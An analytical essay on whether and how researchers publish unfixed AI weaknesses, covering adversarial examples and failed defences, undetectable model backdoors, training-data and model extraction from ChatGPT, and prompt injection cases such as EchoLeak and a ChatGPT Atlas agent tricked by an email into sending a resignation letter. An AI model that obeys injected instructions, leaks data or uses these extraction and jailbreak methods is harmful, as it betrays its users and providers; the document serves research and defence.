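Some researchers do follow the disclosure practices of computer security. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that on 21 January 2026 its researchers sent technical details of the weaknesses they had found to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. They submitted the paper while the disclosure process was still going on, without waiting for a fix. They also supplied a database of prompt templates so that others could reproduce the attack.

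Other researchers believe they have nothing to disclose. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran an automated attacker against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. The successful prompts presented harmful requests as legitimate work, such as academic research or a security exercise. Owiredu-Ashley did not tell the three companies before publishing, reasoning that such framings were already well known and that the study had identified "no novel technical vulnerability". The paper withholds the exact prompts but says other researchers can request them.

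This is a reasonable decision for a small pilot study, and the companies would probably have learned little from the general idea. They could have used the exact prompts to train their models or adjust their filters, but that would have addressed only those prompts.

But the same reasoning could apply to almost any jailbreak, because most belong to a family that someone has already described. Disclosure works best when a flaw is new and someone responsible for it can remove it. Once a structural weakness is public, researchers have less reason to report further examples, which seem already known. They also earn little by reporting them, at least where a company's public bounty excludes jailbreaks. As a result, a vendor may receive the fewest reports about well-known weaknesses that remain unfixed.

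## Adversarial examples: an unfixed weakness and its failed defences

Jailbreaks are a recent form of an older problem. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one demonstration, a well-known network identified a series of altered photographs as ostriches. The method worked on every picture they tried and every network they studied. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had learned from entirely different images, so the flaw was not specific to one network.

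The paper by Szegedy and colleagues offered no fix. They mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and in early results its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 1.6% to under 1.2%. Those results did not cover its resistance to attack.

The weakness became one of the most studied subjects in machine learning despite having no fix, which counts against the idea that unfixable AI weaknesses simply go unpublished. But very little was at stake in 2013. Carlini (2024) recalls in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that adversarial examples used to be of only academic concern because hardly anyone used such models in practice. Several of the researchers worked at Google or Facebook, but neither company had millions of customers relying on the networks the researchers attacked, as Volkswagen had with its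 immobilisers.

### Why tiny changes add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that a simple model can illustrate. The model multiplies each value in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of the *n* values by a small amount *ε*, always in the direction that pushes the total the wrong way, the total changes by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. A bigger picture has more values to change, so the attacker can shift the total further without making any single change more visible.

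In this example, a positive total means "panda", and a total of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker changes each pixel value by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

| Picture | Values | Change in total, worst directions | Typical change in total, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
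| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 6.0 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 × 1,000, colour | 3,000,000 | 120 | 0.07 |

For the middle picture, the total falls from 3 to −3, and the model becomes 95% confident that the panda is something else. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, so ordinary camera noise does no harm.

Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers deliberately make them behave similarly so that they are easier to train. They also showed that a change of about this size could make a real network misidentify a photograph. The invented model has no single wrong weight to patch, because its weakness comes from adding up a very large number of small contributions.

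The 2014 paper did include a mitigation called adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them. On altered images of digits, this cut one network's error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. Much of that improvement applied only to the kind of attack used in training. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot later compared the defences of the time to whack-a-mole. They explained that a model trained on adversarial examples that take little computation to generate usually resists new ones of the same kind, but that methods using more computation usually still fool it.

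### Useful patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness to the data. It defines a feature as any number a model can compute from a picture, such as how furry it looks. Let *y* be the right answer, say 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let *f*(*x*) be the feature's value for picture *x*. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every picture in the most damaging way allowed. Some features are useful but not robust. They help a model classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with changes people don't notice.

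To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each small photograph in a standard collection so that an ordinary model misclassified it, then relabelled it with the model's wrong answer. A dog that the model now classified as a cat got the label "cat", though any person would still see a dog. They trained a new model on only these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about what cats look like.

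In a second experiment, they rebuilt the pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly resistant model.

If this explanation is right, a model that ignores fragile features loses some information that would have made it more accurate. Figures in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* are consistent with this trade-off. A small network with ordinary training classified 93% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 2% under a standard attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 52% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 83%.

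The explanation is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. Under either explanation, the weakness would be structural. Papers of this kind report neither a new attack nor a fix, so even under a strict fix requirement, researchers could probably still use them to publish what they know about an unfixed weakness.

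### Nine defences from 2018

Meanwhile, other researchers kept announcing defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the defences in all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. They broke six completely and one partly, under the conditions each paper had set.

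Attackers usually find adversarial examples by using the gradient, which measures how a model's output responds to small changes in the input. All seven defences made the gradient useless or hard to calculate, so standard attacks failed, but the adversarial examples were still there. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the gradient. The table gives their results for three of the six defences they broke completely and for PixelDefend, another of the seven.

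| Defence | What it does | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel value | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Cleans up the picture | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the picture at random | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws the picture to look more typical | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under the new attack, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Someone who read only the original papers would have thought the best defence reached 80% accuracy on this test, rather than 47%.

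### Thirteen more in 2020

After 2018, researchers tested their defences more carefully, and nearly all tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences accepted at three top machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Most of the defences provided no protection against an attack designed for them.

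Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks, and blamed the failures on how each team had tested its defence. Teams often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

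Breaking all thirteen defences doesn't show that every defence of the period was ineffective, because the auditors chose papers to illustrate different ideas rather than at random. A reviewer pointed out that they had mostly left out defences based on adversarial training, the approach that had withstood attacks in 2018. The auditors did choose their list in advance and report every result, so they weren't hiding any failed attacks.

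### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

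The defences fell into four groups. Some add instructions to the prompt telling the model to concentrate on the user's request. Against two of these, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adapted ones more than 95% of the time. Others train the model on known attacks, and against one of these the success rate rose from 2% with ready-made attacks to 96% with adapted ones. The four filters did slightly better, but even the most resistant let through 71% of attacks. The last group relies on a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Against one of these defences, the attack worked 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the test and 95% when they did.

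The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of the tasks, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested worse than image defences were a decade earlier, because researchers often just rerun a fixed list of old attacks. A model trained on similar attacks can easily do well on such a list.

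They still think filters are worth having, since filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. The success rates also assume a determined attacker with plenty of computing time, so they don't show how often a typical user would succeed.

Carlini worked on all three audits, so they are less independent than audits by three separate teams. But the defences' own authors confirmed the attacks in 2020, which makes it unlikely that the attacks were faulty. The 2025 audit is good evidence that companies can tolerate the publication of unfixed weaknesses, because its authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the broken filters was a Google product.

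### Why reviewers accepted broken defences

A reader in 2018 or 2020 could have found a dozen papers from top conferences, each with a different defence that seemed to fix much of this structural weakness. This matches the case, in the invented example with 100 weaknesses, where point fixes pass as real ones. The audits corrected this impression only for readers who came across them.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, gives three causes:

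- Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for machine-learning researchers with no security training.

- There are too few qualified reviewers. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on such defences, so some were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't judge them.

- Authors have little reason to attack their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely publish.

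Security conferences also accepted flawed defences. Carlini describes one, accepted by IEEE S&P in 2024, with a reported accuracy of over 60% on handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is impossible, because a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. The model must then give the same answer for all ten digits, so it can be right only about 10% of the time. A year earlier, the same conference had accepted a paper that reported resistance to changes of 2.5 on that scale, although no pixel can change by more than 1. Carlini concludes that the reviewers were either unable to review the papers properly or too overworked to do so.

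Weak testing and a shortage of expert reviewers explain most of what happened. A requirement to include fixes was not one of the causes, because the failed defences were published as separate papers and had not been added to attack papers to satisfy reviewers.

Reviewers' preference for solutions may still have contributed. Carlini thought the only way to get a defence accepted was to claim it worked against every kind of attacker, preferably with very high accuracy. Conferences turned down good papers with more modest aims. Suppose one team correctly reports that its defence keeps 45% accuracy under attack, while another reports 80% because of a faulty test. A reviewer who wants a strong result and can't check the test will choose the second paper. Requiring more impressive fixes therefore makes the accepted ones more likely to rest on mistakes.

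Requiring every attack paper to include a tested defence would probably make this worse. The same reviewers would have many more defences to check, and researchers who wrote a defence only to get their attack published would have even less reason to test it hard.

In the three reviews on NeurIPS's page for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), no reviewer asked for a working defence. One doubted that the contribution was significant, because earlier papers had already broken defences with similar techniques. Another, who described themselves as a security expert, considered the paper important because it showed the low quality of the defence papers that conferences were accepting. NeurIPS accepted the paper. This is only one case, and reviewers may be more relaxed about attacks on published defences than about attacks on products.

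### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some results prove that a whole class of defences can't work, rather than breaking one defence at a time. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could hide a backdoor in the model. Anyone with the secret key could then turn a refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application, such as by changing the last digits of the amount requested.

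The researchers proved that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect in practice, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. One method works on any model and uses digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. A bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers will never find an application on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. A second method hides the backdoor even from a bank that can inspect the entire model and its training data, because the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof for the second method covers a few simple kinds of model, not the large networks behind today's chatbots.

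The result also limits what testing can establish about adversarial examples. Suppose someone invents a training method that produces models with no adversarial examples. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, every input to the backdoored model will have an adversarial example, and no efficient test will distinguish that model from an honestly trained one.

Goldwasser and colleagues discussed several mitigations and found problems with each. A customer could demand proof that the company had trained the model honestly, but this would take a lot of extra computation and wouldn't suit a customer who was also paying for the company's expertise. Training the model a little further would not remove the signature backdoors. Adding random noise to each input helps only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations will be. The researchers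 therefore called for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that works without detecting the fault, and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. Its example is a faulty addition program that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums. Suppose the program works with numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and you want to know 20 + 30. You pick a random number, say 47, and ask the program for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. It should answer 67 and 83. You then ask for 67 + 83, which should give 50. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, you will almost certainly get the right answer without learning which sums the program gets wrong.

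The equivalent for a model is to replace one suspicious input with several random ones that look like ordinary data, on which the model is mostly reliable, and work out the answer from its outputs. This works only if the true answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a weighted sum. Recognising photographs doesn't meet that condition, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary. Still, a weakness published without a general fix led to a partial fix within three years. Requiring a working fix first would have delayed the theorem that showed why this kind of fix was needed.

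*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from attackers who can plant a backdoor only by choosing the labels on some of the training data. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and get a detector for it, so these attackers can't keep the trigger secret the way a cryptographic key is. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and these may be very hard to find. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who control the random numbers or edit the model directly, as in the 2022 paper.

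### Are the imagined attackers too powerful?

The audits all assume a capable attacker who knows how the defence works. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that researchers credit attackers with too much ability and knowledge, and that they test a model as if nothing else protected it.

Their main example is a 2023 USENIX Security paper on a model that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the model and knows at least 30% of the week's record requests, or about 24,700 of them. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests. Anyone with the access the attack assumes could probably bypass the model altogether. Real attackers also seem to use simpler methods. On one phishing-detection system, investigators found blurred or cropped images and misspellings, but none of the attacks from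 the academic literature.

The paper also tested a defence that leaves the model unchanged and monitors its users. An attacker preparing an adversarial example normally sends many almost identical pictures in quick succession. Against an adversarially trained model, the attacker succeeded in all 100 trials without monitoring, but in only 7 when a detector looked for similar pictures. Attackers who mixed in enough ordinary pictures could again succeed nearly every time, but they had to send far more queries and guess how long the detector's memory was.

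This is a good argument for judging whole systems as well as models, and it suggests that adversarial examples have done less damage in practice than the literature might lead people to expect. It doesn't vindicate the defences that the audits broke, because the 2018 papers falsely claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Monitoring also can't catch someone who prepares an adversarial example on a different model and sends it only once, which is possible because many examples fool several models. Those who make the argument accept that the model itself has to be robust in that case.

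Their assumptions also fit language models less well. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot needs no special access, and the participants in the 2025 competition succeeded with limited information about the systems they attacked.

The two sides agree about publication more than they appear to. Carlini, who has broken over 30 published defences, also wants conferences to accept defences that protect against a limited but realistic attacker. Researchers could then publish a partial mitigation without calling it a fix.

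### Robustness in 2026

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe the original task of resisting small pixel changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. Theorists are still finding out how widespread the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns a standard design for image recognition, and its title states its main result. Adversarial training still reduces the weakness but does not eliminate it.

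Rando and colleagues doubt that another decade of similar work will do better for language models. With images, researchers could define exactly what an attacker was allowed to do, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and could count the wrong answers. A jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. This makes it harder to build a defence on firm principles and to tell whether it works.

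They acknowledge the opposing view that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may well be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the strongest. Owiredu-Ashley's small study fits both views, since most of its attempts to jailbreak leading models failed but some succeeded. A company that blocks 99% of attempts has made its product much safer for most purposes, but a persistent attacker can keep trying until one works.

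Fixes for individual attacks also make progress harder to measure. Rando and colleagues report that developers often respond to a newly published jailbreak by adding a filter or further training against that particular attack, usually without announcing the change. Users benefit, but if a researcher repeats the experiment a month later and the attack fails, they can't tell whether the company has made the model more robust or only blocked the published example.

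## Training-data extraction from ChatGPT: blocking an exploit without removing the weakness

A language model can store, word for word, some of the text it learns from. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call a passage memorised if some prompt makes the model reproduce it exactly. They got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of such passages, some containing strangers' email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI then blocked the kind of request they had used, but this didn't remove the memorised text from the model.

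### What ChatGPT had memorised

ChatGPT seemed at first to reveal almost none of its training data. When the researchers gave it short scraps of text, a method that worked well on other models, only 0.02% of the tokens (words or parts of words) it produced belonged to passages copied from the web. The figure was at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chatbot training.

The researchers then found that a long repetitive task could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was memorised training data, which ChatGPT produced about 150 times as often as it normally did. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

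OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so to identify memorised text, the researchers compared ChatGPT's outputs with nine terabytes of web text from four public collections. They looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. To set that length, they checked recent news articles for chance overlaps, found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. This method misses a lot of memorised text. When they searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, but only 70 were in their own collection.

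Another test suggested that the chatbot training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages it had revealed. It correctly continued only 3.5% of them for 50 tokens, while the related model did so for 75%. A company that tested the chatbot in the ordinary way would have thought it leaked very little.

### Six weeks of filtering

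Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper, according to the team's article, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. On 31 July the team realised that the output matched public training data. Other people had noticed the behaviour by early August but had not recognised the text as training data. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the usual 90-day wait.

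OpenAI responded by filtering requests. In *Bye Bye Bye*, an account of security research at Dropbox, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) write that around the time the attack was published, OpenAI began refusing prompts that repeated a single token. A few days later, 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a breach of its rules.

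In January 2024, about six weeks after publication, Breitenbach and Wood got past the filter by slightly varying the attack. GPT-3.5 produced text from a software manual, and GPT-4, on which the original attack had not worked, produced a passage from Genesis. The matching passages they list for GPT-3.5 were all shorter than 50 tokens, so the earlier study would not have counted them, but OpenAI confirmed both findings. Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January, and OpenAI had widened the filter by 29 January.

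### Exploits and vulnerabilities

Nasr and colleagues had warned that other attacks might work. In their article, they define a vulnerability as a flaw open to attack, and an exploit as an attack that uses the flaw. They draw a comparison with a program that inserts whatever users type into its database commands. A firewall can stop one exploit by blocking a dangerous phrase, but attackers can get the same result in other ways until a programmer changes how the program handles that input.

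The exploit was a prompt that asked ChatGPT to repeat a word. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training data and that a prompt could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. The team called a filter for repeated words "just a patch to the exploit, not a fix for the vulnerability", so the filter is a point fix.

A record saying only that the reported attack no longer works would be true, and a reader could confirm it by trying the attack. But the reader would probably also conclude that ChatGPT had stopped revealing training data, or even that it no longer memorised any. Some of the press coverage could have left that impression. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that OpenAI had patched the vulnerability. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* called it mitigated,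 although its writer still had some success with a version of the model on Microsoft's Azure service. A short summary by OODA Loop kept the distinction between blocking the exploit and removing the weakness. The paper thanks OpenAI for help in "mitigating the vulnerability", so a reader who skipped the team's article could easily have missed that distinction.

Nasr and colleagues warned against training models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. A company that wrongly believed OpenAI had solved the problem might see no need to follow this advice and train its own chatbot on customers' letters. The chatbot could memorise those letters even if it refused every request to repeat a word forever.

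### Stealing a model's last layer

In March 2024, eight of the ten researchers and six others released *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), about a weakness that was easier to patch. They recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models using only the interface that paying customers used.

The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token the model might write next. GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, but a model's internal list is typically only a few thousand numbers long, so the scores can't all vary independently. For example, a tiny model might have two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and score its three tokens as *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b* and 3*a*. Someone who sees only the scores might record 3, 0, 3, then 3, 3, 6, then 6, 9, 15. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so the scores depend on only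 two independent numbers. With enough scores from a real model, an outsider can use similar reasoning to work out the length of the internal list and the last layer itself, apart from a mathematical transformation that outsiders can't determine.

Providers didn't show customers all the scores, but customers could work them out by combining two features. One made chosen tokens more or less likely, which helps developers keep a model's answers to a fixed format. The other reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens. With both, the researchers recovered the last layers of the older models ada and babbage for under $20. They also measured the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list. OpenAI confirmed the figure and asked them not to publish it. They estimated that copying that model's last layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, but did not try it.

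Carlini and colleagues discuss eight defences. A provider could forbid customers from using both features in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also replace the first feature with a list of banned tokens, which would stop the attack but give developers less control. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it cost more.

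These changes do more than the ChatGPT filter because the attack depends on information about the scores, and the provider controls how much of it to release. But the short internal list remains. The researchers also had a version of the attack that didn't need the reported probabilities, though it took about 15 times as many queries, and they warned that other settings might leak the same information. The weakness is therefore easier to patch than memorisation, but a provider could expose it again by adding a convenient new feature.

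### Two papers, with and without a fix

A strict requirement to include a fix would have allowed the paper on the last layer but blocked the one on ChatGPT, which tested no new defence. The researchers published both, and OpenAI cooperated each time. This counts against the claim that researchers can't publish structural weaknesses. But seven of the ChatGPT paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor that had less reason than OpenAI to object to the paper.

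The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing the ChatGPT attack. For the attack that extracted models' last layer, they told every provider they knew to be vulnerable and made sure that mitigations were in place before publishing. Nobody knows how long they would have waited if no mitigation had existed. Another team had found the same weakness independently, so a long delay might not have kept it secret.

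The need for permission, rather than for a fix, kept some results out of the 2024 paper. The researchers name Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but report attacks only on OpenAI's models, the only deployed ones for which they had advance permission. A provider can keep measurements of its product out of the literature by refusing permission, whether or not it has a fix.

Both papers also passed peer review. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper on the last layer in 2024. The ChatGPT study appeared at ICLR in 2025, in a revised version with a second attack. Its longer wait is only weak evidence that reviewers disliked an unfixed weakness, since the researchers were still developing attacks in early 2024.

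### Extraction from later models

The revised version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), explains that OpenAI had patched the original attack but that the general problem remained. The second attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is sold so that customers can change how a model behaves by training it further on their own examples. After fine-tuning, 24% of GPT-3.5's responses and 20% of GPT-4's contained memorised text, up from 0.3% and 1%. The experiments cost $3 and $30. The researchers thought this attack would be harder to patch without significant changes to the service.

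In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four deployed models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, with a jailbreak if it refused. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered, counting only long passages that matched the book almost exactly.

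| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. They mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Still, a filter on one kind of request clearly hadn't solved the problem across the industry.

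Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and gave them 90 days. When the period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems, and the researchers published. A rule requiring a fix before publication would have held the paper back. The companies had a legal reason to dislike the findings, because courts were considering whether memorised text infringes copyright.

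Researchers can also overstate a structural weakness. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) presents evidence that fine-tuning makes deployed models recall copyrighted books, with up to 85–90% of a book "covered". Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, which can occur by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to recall, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from the summary.

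The study did not test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score goes without any memorisation. In one comparison, its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on invented stories, and the model still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described the comparison's results as near-zero extraction. Cooper, who co-wrote the other extraction papers discussed here, accepts that the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorised text. The weakness is well established, and the dispute is about how much this study proved.

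### Reducing memorisation itself

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that found models memorise more when they are larger and when text is repeated in their training data. Developers can therefore try removing duplicates before training. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of an open model, Pythia, trained with and without this step. The last column gives their estimate, probably too low, of how many different 50-token sequences an attacker could extract.

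| Model | Duplicates removed | Share of output memorised | Sequences an attacker could extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | No | 0.45% | 4.37 million |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Yes | 0.58% | 4.15 million |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | No | 0.55% | 6.76 million |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Yes | 0.60% | 6.76 million |

Removing duplicates cut the estimated total by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one. Both models then produced memorised text slightly more often, which the researchers couldn't explain. They blamed the poor result on a removal method that was too coarse. A finer search might do better, but it would take more computing and could remove phrases that a model should be able to reproduce, such as standard legal wording.

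Developers could also train models for less time. Companies often train a small model for longer than is efficient, because it then performs as well as a larger one but costs less to run. Nasr and colleagues found that such models memorise more of their training data. Shorter training would reduce memorisation, but matching the performance would then require a larger model, and larger models also tend to memorise more.

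Differential privacy is the only method with a mathematical limit on leakage, according to the blog post *What Your Fine-Tuned LLM Is Leaking About Its Training Data* (2026). During training, developers cap how much any one example can change the model and add random noise to the changes. In the simplest version of the guarantee, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy. The cap and the noise also make it harder for the model to learn useful facts that appear only once or twice. Training requires more computation too, because each example's effect must be calculated separately.

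The guarantee weakens quickly when the training data repeats a text. If *ε* is 1, the factor for a single example is about 2.7, but for ten copies it is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Developers would therefore also need to remove duplicates. Even then, differential privacy would protect a letter that appears once in the training data much better than a famous novel that thousands of web pages quote.

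## Prompt injection: a shared weakness recorded as separate product bugs

To explain why OpenAI's filter had not fixed ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues drew a comparison with a database program that has a flaw called SQL injection, which programmers can reliably fix. Prompt injection looks like the same mistake, since a language model can follow text in a web page or email as if its user had written it, but nobody has found a way to make the model itself immune.

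### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. If the programmer pastes the visitor's text straight into a database command, a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database then treats that text as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

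A language model has no separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the email the user wants summarised all go into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can put labels around the email and tell the model to ignore any orders inside them, but the labels and the warning are tokens in the same sequence. They make the model less likely to obey the email, but it still might.

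David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out this difference in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, after noticing that many experienced web-security specialists assumed the two flaws were alike. Because a model doesn't distinguish instructions from data, David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. Organisations should therefore limit the damage a confused model can do. If they can't accept the remaining risk, they may have to do without the model.

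Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to attack the agent, found a new class of successful attacks, and released an updated agent trained to resist them. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email got the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI expects to keep finding and patching such attacks for years. It thinks this can make them rarer and more expensive, but says firm guarantees are hard to give.

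OpenAI sells the agent and had an incentive to describe the problem as temporary, so its admission is good evidence that the weakness is structural. Public statements about the weakness from a government agency and a leading vendor are also evidence that it isn't simply being suppressed.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that they could steal company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot read the email while answering one of the employee's questions, it could pass internal information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

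Microsoft already had several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions and another that removed links to outside sites. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each of them.

The repair took five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. One reason was that the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had not affected any of them. Aim published on 11 June.

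Microsoft's statement did not explain what it had changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming outside content, which blocks the route the stolen data took. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. These options address the cause more directly, but customers who turn them on lose any answer that depends on those messages.

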